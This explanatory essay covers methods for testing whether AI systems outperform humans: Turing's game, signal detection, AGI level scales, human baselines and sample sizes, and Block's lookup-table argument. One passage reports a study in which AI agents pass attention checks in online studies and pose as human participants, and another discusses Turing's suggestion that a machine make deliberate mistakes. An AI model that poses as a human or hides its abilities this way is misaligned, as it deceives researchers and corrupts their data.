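# Testing whether machines respond better than humans: methods, evidence and expected dates

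## What it would mean to test human-level capability

A test of human-level capability gives people and a machine the same question, signal or task and compares their responses. Researchers have compared the two on diagnosis, drug advice and business decisions, with machines doing better in some comparisons and people in others. The result depends heavily on which people, tasks, grading method and time limits the tester chooses beforehand. These choices also determine whether a forecast such as "machines will outperform humans before 2100" can be judged right or wrong.

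A patient came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that had travelled to the lungs. The patient improved, then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. When researchers later gave the records to a reasoning model from OpenAI, it correctly pointed to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), the model did better overall than two experienced physicians when the researchers graded its diagnoses of real emergency patients at three moments between triage and admission. It used only the information the physicians had at the time.

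Somebody still had to decide whose diagnosis was better, which is fairly easy because the hospital often finds out later what the patient had. But the comparison covered only part of the job. The model read text, while a physician in an emergency room also looks at the patient and listens. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, doubts the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

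The tester presents a person or machine with a stimulus, such as a question, an image, a situation or a task. The response is what the person or machine says or does next, and the tester infers capability from many responses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), defines capability by what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism inside. It distinguishes capability from propensity, which is what the system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks.

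Responses can be misleading about the capabilities of both machines and people. A system can produce very different results when it repeats a complex task, as Burnell and colleagues warn, so a single failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, point out that much of what people perceive never appears in their explicit reports, so a test that asks only for explicit descriptions can make human and machine perception look further apart than they are. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) credits Firestone with the general point that performance on a task may not reflect the underlying competence.

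"Human level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the people and the tasks. Google DeepMind tested its medical assistant, the AI co-clinician, on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 600 questions about drugs. The system scored 73.3%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. Primary care doctors scored 61.3% with reference books and 48.3% without, so the human level on this benchmark differs by 13 percentage points depending on whether the doctors can use them.

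Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same problem on a larger scale. The term usually means a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A later definition, in a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, requires systems to learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created, and includes no human standard. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that did most paid work better than people but learned nothing new after its release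 would meet OpenAI's definition but arguably not Goertzel and Pennachin's.

### Better, faster, and over a wider range

"Machines have overtaken people" can mean that machines respond better, that they respond sooner, or that their responses stay good over a wider range of stimuli. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic faster and more accurately than people but can do little else.

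In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined an exchange in which someone asks a respondent to add 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the respondent answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. A calculator gives the correct sum at once, so it beats the respondent on quality and speed for this stimulus. But the exchange opens with a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the respondent declines and the calculator can't respond to at all.

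Even on a single task, a response can be correct but too slow. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard in time to avoid a collision. Fixing a software bug is less urgent, but a fix in one minute is still worth more than the same fix in six hours. They leave speed out of their list of mental faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it on every task. A response could therefore be defined as superior if it is better by a rule fixed in advance, or equally good and faster. The rule has to include a deadline for any task where a late answer can be useless.

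The evidence on range is the most mixed. The co-clinician that outperformed doctors on drug questions did worse than experienced doctors in simulated telemedicine visits, particularly at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. Outside medicine, *EuroExec* (2026) reports a test with 413 open-ended questions of the kind European executives face. Human experts solved over 90% of them and the best models about half, even though an answer needed only 60% of a checklist and three points out of five on a grading scale to count as solved. No tester can try every situation, so a claim about range rests on a sample of stimuli, and its strength depends on how the tester drew that sample.

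All of this together could be called "superior stimulus response", meaning better or faster responses than humans give to the same wide range of stimuli. No established test has that name, but some tests cover parts of this ability. For example, *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes to look for superintelligence by testing whether a machine can reproduce celebrated achievements of great human minds.

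The closest thing to a standard method in stimulus-and-response terms is signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to human and machine detection for more than half a century. Its main service, as *A signal Improvement to signal detection* (2020) explains, is to measure sensitivity separately from response bias. Suppose a radiologist flags 90% of the scans that contain a tumour and 10% of the scans that don't, while a machine flags 99% and 50%. The machine misses far fewer tumours. The theory converts each rate into a position z on the normal curve and subtracts:

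d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The radiologist gets 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and the machine 2.33 − 0 = 2.33. By this measure, the radiologist is slightly better at telling tumours from healthy tissue, and the machine mostly just raises the alarm more often. A hospital most concerned about missing tumours might still prefer the machine. Both conclusions are defensible, so the tester has to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

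### Why Turing changed the question

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it within a paragraph. He argued that if common usage fixes the meaning of "machine" and "think", the question should be answered by an opinion survey such as a Gallup poll, which he found absurd. He later called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". His replacement was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. One can measure the machine's performance by counting how often the interrogator is wrong.

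Turing also used typed messages to try to make the conditions fair. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, so he limited the game to abilities that can be shown through questions and answers.

The imitation game does not measure whether a machine responds better than a person. Turing saw that a machine could give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, and he suggested that it make deliberate mistakes. To pass, a machine may therefore have to give a worse answer and take longer to give it. Testing whether machines respond better than people requires a comparison in which judges who do not know the source of each response grade both or pick the better one.

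Turing's contemporary Geoffrey Jefferson objected that writing a sonnet proves nothing unless the machine writes it because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard would also stop anyone from knowing that other people think, and that we rely on the "polite convention" that everyone does. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious but thought his question could be answered without solving that mystery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether a machine will reach a given score in the game from the conceptual question of whether that score would show thought or intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block's conceptual objection is that something could in principle produce all the right words without having any intelligence.

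A test of capability can leave that dispute open. The patient with lupus benefits from the right diagnosis whether or not the model understands the disease as a physician does. But testers can measure understanding in one sense. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, in which the examiner asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student has learnt something "parrot fashion". A student who has only memorised the answer fails when the question changes. Understanding in this sense means coping with a range of questions, so testers can probe it with more varied stimuli. A comparison test cannot show whether the machine feels anything.

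### What makes the claim testable

A claim is testable when researchers name the people, the tasks and the scoring rule, hold conditions equal, and state which result would count as failure. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) is a small study that clearly shows all of these elements. The people were physicians at the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School. The tasks were 70 consecutive queries the centre received between June and October 2023, nearly all about individual patients. Three evaluators with one, four and 23 years of experience saw each query with two answers labelled A and B, rated the quality of information from one to five, and said which answer was better. The researchers had calculated in advance that they needed at least 67 queries for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

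All three evaluators rated the chatbot's answers lower than the physicians' and found factual errors in them more often. The least experienced evaluator gave the physicians a median rating of five and the chatbot two. The chatbot was the free 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, so the result is not evidence about current systems.

Even in this comparison, the conditions were not equal. The chatbot received each query as the clinician had typed it, including unexplained abbreviations, with no further instructions. A team drafted each human answer, and a senior physician had to approve it. This is the right comparison for deciding whether a ward doctor should ask ChatGPT instead of ringing the centre, but not for deciding whether the model knows more pharmacology than a physician does.

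*TasteVal* (2026) is an example of tighter matching. It compares AI systems with 24 researchers on how well they choose and interpret experiments. The researchers had experience directly related to their tasks and were given 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field first. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI model to write the code. The best human attempt became the baseline, so "expert level" here means the best of several well-prepared specialists, which is a much higher standard than a typical specialist.

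A stated scoring rule does not remove every doubt. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark for clinical work, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the company's product for clinicians, while doctors' own answers scored 43.7 even with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for the machine. But OpenAI designed the test, sells the product and announced the result, and Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both tasks and results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, adds requirements that matter as much. Evaluators must report how many people took part, the uncertainty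 in their scores, and any important difference between the human test and the machine's.

"Machines will one day be more intelligent than us" meets none of these conditions, and no observation could count against it. A testable prediction would be that, on 200 new queries to the Hannover centre, blinded clinical pharmacologists will prefer the machine's answer more often than the physicians'. Counting their preferences could quickly show this to be false.

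### Three questions about the century

The question of whether machines will surpass people by 2100 consists of three questions that may have different answers: whether someone can run the test, whether a machine will pass it, and whether people will accept the result.

Researchers already run the test for single kinds of task. A test across the whole of human cognition is harder. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Many good benchmarks are also public, so their questions may have been in the systems' training data. Testing is expensive too. The *EuroExec* evaluation took more than 4,000 hours of experts' time for 413 questions, or nearly ten hours a question. These look like problems of money and organisation, and there is plenty of time to solve them before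 2100.

Some definitions are too broad to test in full. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) takes up the mathematician I. J. Good's definition of a superintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Nobody can test every activity against everyone, so a tester has to settle for a finite list of tasks and a sample of people, and accept that someone outside the sample might have done better.

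Whether a machine will pass depends on which finite version of the test the tester picks, and a forecast that doesn't specify one cannot be scored. A missed date is also weak evidence about the quality of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing's game, which has an adjustable length and pass rate, could be a good test even if his forecast for the year 2000 was wrong.

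People do not always accept a machine as intelligent or prefer it when it performs well. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing definition, and Scientific American notes that chess lost much of its standing as a proxy for thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People sometimes prefer a human for reasons other than accuracy. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, participants preferred information from a human doctor to better information from an AI, but choosing the AI also meant having no contact with a physician. Doctors may care less about the source. Internal medicine physicians in a randomised study rated AI-generated advice as highly as a specialist's, regardless of which source they believed it came from, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation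 Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026).

Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter does not specify which humans a machine must outperform, which work counts as most of the valuable work, or what score would show that the machine outperforms them. The panel will have to decide these points unless the parties settle them first.

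## Choosing the people to compare with and the pass mark

The panel that checks a claim by OpenAI could compare the machine with an ordinary adult, a trained professional, the best person in a field or a whole team. The same answers can pass against one and fail against another.

Suppose that 2% of adults in some country read Japanese, and that a machine translates Japanese as well as the median person among them. It translates better than half of those who read Japanese and everyone who doesn't, or 99% of adults. A journalist could truthfully report that figure, but a publisher looking for a translator would consider the machine a middling candidate.

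Comparing a machine with a team instead of an individual, as the Hannover study did with its chatbot, raises the standard a lot. If five specialists each solve 60% of the problems in their field, independently of one another, the chance that all five fail on a given problem is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The team therefore solves about 99%, provided its members recognise a correct solution when a colleague shows them one. A machine that solves 80% does better than any of the specialists but much worse than the team. Real colleagues tend to get stuck on the same problems, so the gain would be smaller in practice. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a much larger team, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. That comparison may be useful for thinking about superintelligence, but it can't be run as a test.

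Published definitions of AGI also use different comparison groups, so two people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether AGI exists. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a "well-educated adult" and scores them from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, uses "weak" AGI for a general-purpose system at average human level and "partial" AGI for one that does most tasks at expert level.

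### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Most of the performance levels are percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in the table below in September 2023, and they describe the placings as approximate.

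| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
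| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentile refers only to adults who have the skill. For English writing, for example, a machine is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The Japanese translation machine would therefore be at Level 2, even though it does better than 99% of the population.

Evaluators can easily slip from one comparison group to the other. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL·E 2 at Level 3 because it makes better images than most people can draw. But Level 3 requires a system to beat 90% of the people who can draw well, and most people can't. Morris and colleagues also suspect that DALL·E 2 is only "Competent" in ordinary use, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images. So a machine's level can depend on who uses it as well as on whom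 it is compared with.

A general system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make it more general but aren't required. Morris and colleagues decline to say how many tasks count as "most". They expect a very high percentage but probably not 100%, since we consider people generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven too. Without a set percentage, the scale has no complete pass mark. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 85% of the tasks is an "Expert AGI" if "most" means at least 80%, but not if it means at least 90%.

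Showing that a system falls short is easier, because the tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

The scale also has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this division. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses five grades, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Five grades describe a partly general system better, but someone still has to decide which grade counts as human.

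### Ten faculties and a profile

Burnell, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more detailed framework in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

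The tester first gives the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, preferably held-out tasks that no system can have trained on. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Finally, the tester calculates what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

Equal tools are important because a tool can change what a task measures. If the system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures memory. Burnell and colleagues want the people to have at least the same tools as the system, and they would decide case by case whether a tool defeats the test's purpose.

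Burnell and colleagues say the comparison group should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). They want to capture the full range of human ability and the knowledge people usually gain through schooling. This group is very different from the skilled adults in Levels of AGI. For example, their framework includes medical knowledge under memory. If one adult in 200 is a doctor, a machine could know more medicine than 99% of the sample and still know less than every doctor in it.

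According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A typical person would not be above the median on all ten, because people's abilities are uneven too. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would manage it. The real share is higher because human abilities are correlated to some extent.

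A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match most people in the sample on every faculty, but it still loses to 1% of them on each. If these are different people each time, 10% of the sample beats it at something. Burnell and colleagues ask for further scrutiny even at this level, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. For example, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen adults include someone with a one-in-a-million talent is about 0.1%.

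They considered a stricter rule, under which the system must match the best person in the sample on every faculty. But the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to quantify. One exceptionally gifted participant can raise the maximum considerably, and the next sample may include nobody comparable.

Flawed tasks can also make a percentile wrong. A poorly worded prompt can lower a score, and a task meant to test reasoning may mostly test memory. It is also unclear what a given percentile means for practical work. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

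### How many people are enough

Sample size limits the claims a baseline can support. If a machine outperforms a share p of the population, it beats all of n randomly chosen people with probability pⁿ.

A machine exactly at the 95th percentile has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of beating 20 random people in a row, so that result would be unsurprising. Its chance of beating 59 in a row is about 4.8% (0.95⁵⁹), and a machine below the 95th percentile would have an even lower chance. If a machine beats all 59, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it is above the 95th percentile.

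Solving pⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n gives the general rule:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

The number of people rises quickly with the claim, and it rises by more than half again if a single person beats the machine.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | People needed if the machine beats everyone | People needed if one person beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 5 | 8 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 29 | 46 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 59 | 93 |
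| Above the 99th percentile | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to fix the number of people beforehand, because recruiting a few more after every loss until the result looks good would make the 95% meaningless. No random sample can show that a machine outperforms 100% of humans, as Level 5 requires. To support that claim, the tester has to seek out the best people, as IBM did when it matched Deep Blue against Kasparov.

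Many human baselines are tiny by this standard. In *TasteVal*, at least two researchers attempted each task. If only two did, a machine exactly at the median of such researchers would beat both a quarter of the time. Winning one task is therefore weak evidence of the machine's percentile, and estimating it requires results from many tasks.

Large baselines are expensive, especially for the Levels of AGI, where each skill needs its own sample of skilled adults. Testing 100 skills against 299 people each would take almost 30,000 human sessions. Burnell and colleagues can use the same people for all ten faculties, which is far cheaper but includes few specialists. If one adult in 200 is a doctor, a sample of 299 adults will include one or two doctors on average, and about 22% of such samples will include none.

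All of this assumes that the tester picks people at random, that luck plays no part in the scores, and that the participants try. If a machine outscores all 299 volunteers from one university, that supports a claim about the students there who volunteer for studies, but it is weak evidence about adults in general.

### How baselines go wrong

Many claims about human performance don't include these calculations. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, cites Wei and colleagues (2025) for the complaint that developers' reports can describe a model as "above human average" without clearly defining the level of expertise behind that average. The standard requires evaluators to describe who the participants were, how they recruited them and how they got them to perform. An evaluator with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their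 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the standard and found noticeable differences between what companies reported and what it requires. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so an evaluator can meet it by fully describing a bad baseline.

**Few participants.** *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor data from industrial robots, takes its human baseline from one robotics expert, who answered 60 questions and could use any tools except language models. On questions about what the robot was doing, the expert scored 0.962 and the best of six models scored 0.712. On questions about the effects of an event such as a collision, the scores were 0.980 and 0.662. But on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had gone differently, the expert scored only 0.625, and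 at least one model scored higher.

One expert is enough to show that the questions are answerable, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The result also makes it hard to blame the models' low scores on ambiguous questions, but it doesn't show where the models would rank among robotics experts. The counterfactual result is even harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to a lack of good tools for this kind of prediction. They also acknowledge that their answer key is approximate, because it comes from repeat runs of a physical robot whose starting state is never exactly the same. With only one participant, it is difficult to tell a hard question from an unreliable answer in the key or the expert having a bad day.

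Participants who get the same fee however they do may click at random, which lowers the human average. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random clickers will score about 25%. If people who try average 80% and a third of the participants click at random, the overall average falls to 62%. A machine that scores 70% then looks better than the average person. The median would move much less, which is a good reason to report it.

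Researchers often include attention checks to catch careless participants. But *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents can now sign up for online studies, pass those checks and submit answers that look human, and that current detection methods miss them. A human baseline from an online study may therefore include answers from AI agents.

Someone who has to answer within two seconds may know the answer and still get it wrong. *CogArena* has AI agents do ten psychology experiments in a web browser, where human participants usually respond under time pressure. Fernandez and colleagues switched off the response deadlines for the agents so that a slow response wouldn't count as a missed trial. That makes sense for finding out what the agents can do, but people in such experiments don't normally get the same allowance. *TasteVal* addresses the problem by giving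 people paid preparation and setting equal time limits.

**Borrowed figures.** No human participants have done *CogArena*'s versions of the experiments. Of its 31 human baselines for accuracy, 24 come from data that the original studies released. Fernandez and colleagues compare an agent's result x with the human mean μ and standard deviation σ:

score = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. An agent that matches the average participant scores 0.5, and one a standard deviation better scores 0.84. Four inexpensive models averaged 0.345 in the sessions with enough data to judge, compared with 0.159 for a program that pressed random keys.

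Fernandez and colleagues explicitly don't claim that this result shows the models are worse than the average person, because the people did the original experiments and the agents did new versions, so some of the gap may come from the changes. They plan to collect human data on their own platform next.

The formula also estimates a percentile from a curve instead of counting the people who scored lower. This is reasonable near the average, but a claim about the 99th percentile depends on the far end of the curve, and a study of 50 people has on average 0.5 participants above that percentile.

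Tired, rushed or poorly paid people score below their ability, so most of these faults make the machine look better than it is. Human scores taken from elsewhere can be too high or too low.

### Whether there is a single human level

Even with a perfect baseline, researchers would still have to decide whether to judge human-level performance by a single pass mark. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current systems have already reached human level by the standard we apply to each other.

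Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes writers who conclude that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than language models now provide. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. We can't directly check that other people understand, so we infer it from what they say and do, and no single test is decisive.

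Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues accept. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the leading language models have reached the expert tier, and they don't require the superhuman tier because few humans would meet it.

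The argument works well against anyone who demands perfection. Most people would fail the expert tier, and it would be odd to say that a machine lacks general intelligence just because it hasn't revolutionised physics.

One objection is that Chen and colleagues shift their standard. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias", even though humans can control a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two can differ. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, apes presumably have general intelligence, but nobody would say that they match people at most cognitive tasks.

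More seriously, the same evidence may not justify the same conclusion about a person and a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough, but if you knew many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes, you would want better evidence.

Maudlin's point about whether a machine is really intelligent also applies to what it can do. Human abilities usually occur in familiar combinations. Someone who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, so nobody checks. A tester can't assume the same of a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of IQ tests. Language models can score above the human average on them, but a person's score matters only because it may correlate with other abilities, and that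 correlation need not hold in a machine. Testing machines fairly may therefore mean giving them more tasks than we would give a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale. They expect AI to remain what they call "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. They object that people revise the "human-level" standard when machines meet it, and that the standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Any formula that combines them into a single number is arbitrary, and there will always be an equally plausible formula that gives a very different result.

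Suppose a machine is at the 99th percentile on seven of Burnell and colleagues' faculties and the 20th on the other three. A simple average of its percentiles is 75, which puts it above the median person. If the three weak faculties carry 70% of the weight, the average is 44, and the machine falls below the median. If it has to be above the median on every faculty, it fails because of the three weak ones.

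Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that a bizarre mistake on an easy task doesn't by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. Burnell and colleagues say a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. These positions are compatible, because a machine can be very capable in general without matching people on every faculty.

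Chilson and Schwitzgebel also call the human standard unprincipled, since it favours whatever our species is good at. That is a fair criticism of using it to define intelligence, but it matters less for a test of whether machines surpass people, which has to use people as the standard. The problem of weights is harder to avoid. Reporting a profile of ten percentiles postpones it, but a forecast or a contract needs a yes-or-no answer, and somebody has to choose the rule for getting that answer from the profile.

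The requirements of a particular job can often settle the rule for passing. A hospital that wants a machine to assess emergency patients can list what the machine must get right and require a pass on each item, so that excellent diagnosis doesn't make up for missed warning signs. There is no equivalent list for human cognition as a whole. Current systems have passed by Chen and colleagues' tiers, but nobody could reliably say in March 2026 whether they met the rule of beating the median on all ten faculties, because Burnell and colleagues judged the existing benchmarks insufficient to test it.

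## Choosing the questions and tasks

Even a benchmark that filled those gaps would contain a few thousand questions at most, while the claim that machines respond better than people also covers questions nobody has asked yet. Inferring that claim from benchmark results is a sampling problem, much like predicting an election from a poll.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses a dartboard to show why a test needs many randomly chosen questions. The board is black except for a red region of unknown size. Someone throws darts at random, and 75% of them land in the red. If only four darts were thrown, this is weak evidence that the red region covers more than half the board, because three or more would land in the red 31% of the time even if it covered exactly half. If 100 were thrown, the red region almost certainly covers more than half.

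Now let the board be all the stimuli in some range, and the red region the ones a machine handles well. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, says for the sake of argument that a machine has a general capacity if it can handle half of the range. He passes any machine that succeeds on at least three quarters of a random sample of k stimuli. The chance that a machine below the bar passes by luck is then less than

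e^(−k/16)

For 100 stimuli this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. The formula overstates the risk, since an exact calculation for 100 stimuli gives about 1 in 3.5 million. (For 300 stimuli Shieber prints 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives 1 in 140 million. Nothing in the argument depends on this.)

The sample must be much larger when the bar and the pass mark are close together. If the bar is 80% and the pass mark 82.5%, the exponent shrinks from k/16 to k/640, and 4,000 stimuli are needed for the guarantee that 100 gave before. A few hundred questions can therefore show that a machine is far above some level, but they are weak evidence that it is slightly better than people.

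All of this assumes that the questions are chosen at random. Somebody wrote or picked most benchmark questions, so we can't use them to estimate how often one of the two, machine or human, responds better than the other. Nobody can draw a random sample from everything a person might say, so the tester has to define a narrower range and sample from that. The Hannover drug study did this well by taking consecutive queries from one centre, so its result supports a claim about the queries that centre receives.

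If the claim is about responses in general, the test should also include unfamiliar tasks. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes close variants of almost any textbook exercise, so a system's score on such exercises is weak evidence of how well it would do on new tasks.

Finally, the questions have to stay secret. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to topics the programmers prepared the machine for. The transcript looks exactly like one from a genuine pass, so strictly speaking, only the person who chose the questions has proof that the pass was genuine. An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Shieber that published experiments have the same weakness. He agreed that readers rely on trust in the publishing system, which they can base partly on how often results replicate.

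### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's objection to behavioural tests uses an extreme example of a prepared machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines programmers who list every conversation two parties could type in an hour where one party always responds sensibly. To keep that party's replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine then only has to search the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for an hour. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

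The idea extends beyond typing to physical action. Suppose a robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. In principle, programmers could store an action for each sequence so that the robot acts as a person would in every situation.

Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He rules out certain processes, such as looking everything up, but doesn't require the process to resemble ours. He thinks that if Martians talked and traded with us and made good films, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

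A machine that looks up its answers in a stored table would pass a test but fail on most other questions if the table covered little beyond the test questions. A complete table would hardly be a problem for a comparison of responses, since a correct diagnosis helps the patient however the machine found it.

Block knew that his table of conversations would be enormous. He took the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, since one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence means. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit inside a head.

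### Why nobody could build the table

Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible and works out how long a conversation it could survive in our universe. He uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. Text is so predictable that each extra character only doubles the number of plausible texts, though there are 27 characters to choose from if we count the space. A conversation of 1,000 characters is about 200 words, or a minute of speech. The number of plausible exchanges of that length is

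2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

This is a cautious count. If every string of letters and spaces were a possible exchange, there would be 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹.

Shieber first estimates how much the universe could store by dividing it into the smallest cells that physics seems to allow, each about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and putting one bit in each. This gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Work in quantum gravity gives a much lower limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, because the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. According to Shieber, this limit holds however finely matter can be divided, so Block's idea of a table inside a head fails too.

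A programmer could shrink the table by storing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type, so that the number of entries depends only on what the interrogator types. If the interrogator types 500 of the 1,000 characters, the table needs 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁵⁰. That is still 10³⁰ times more than the universe could hold if each entry took one bit.

Storing only some of the exchanges doesn't help either if the questions are random. A table of 10¹²⁰ exchanges out of 10³⁰¹ would contain a randomly chosen one with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸¹. Shieber's argument therefore depends on random selection as well as the physical limit on storage. A pass on a random sample shows that the machine can probably handle at least half of all the exchanges, and half of 10³⁰¹ is still far too many to store.

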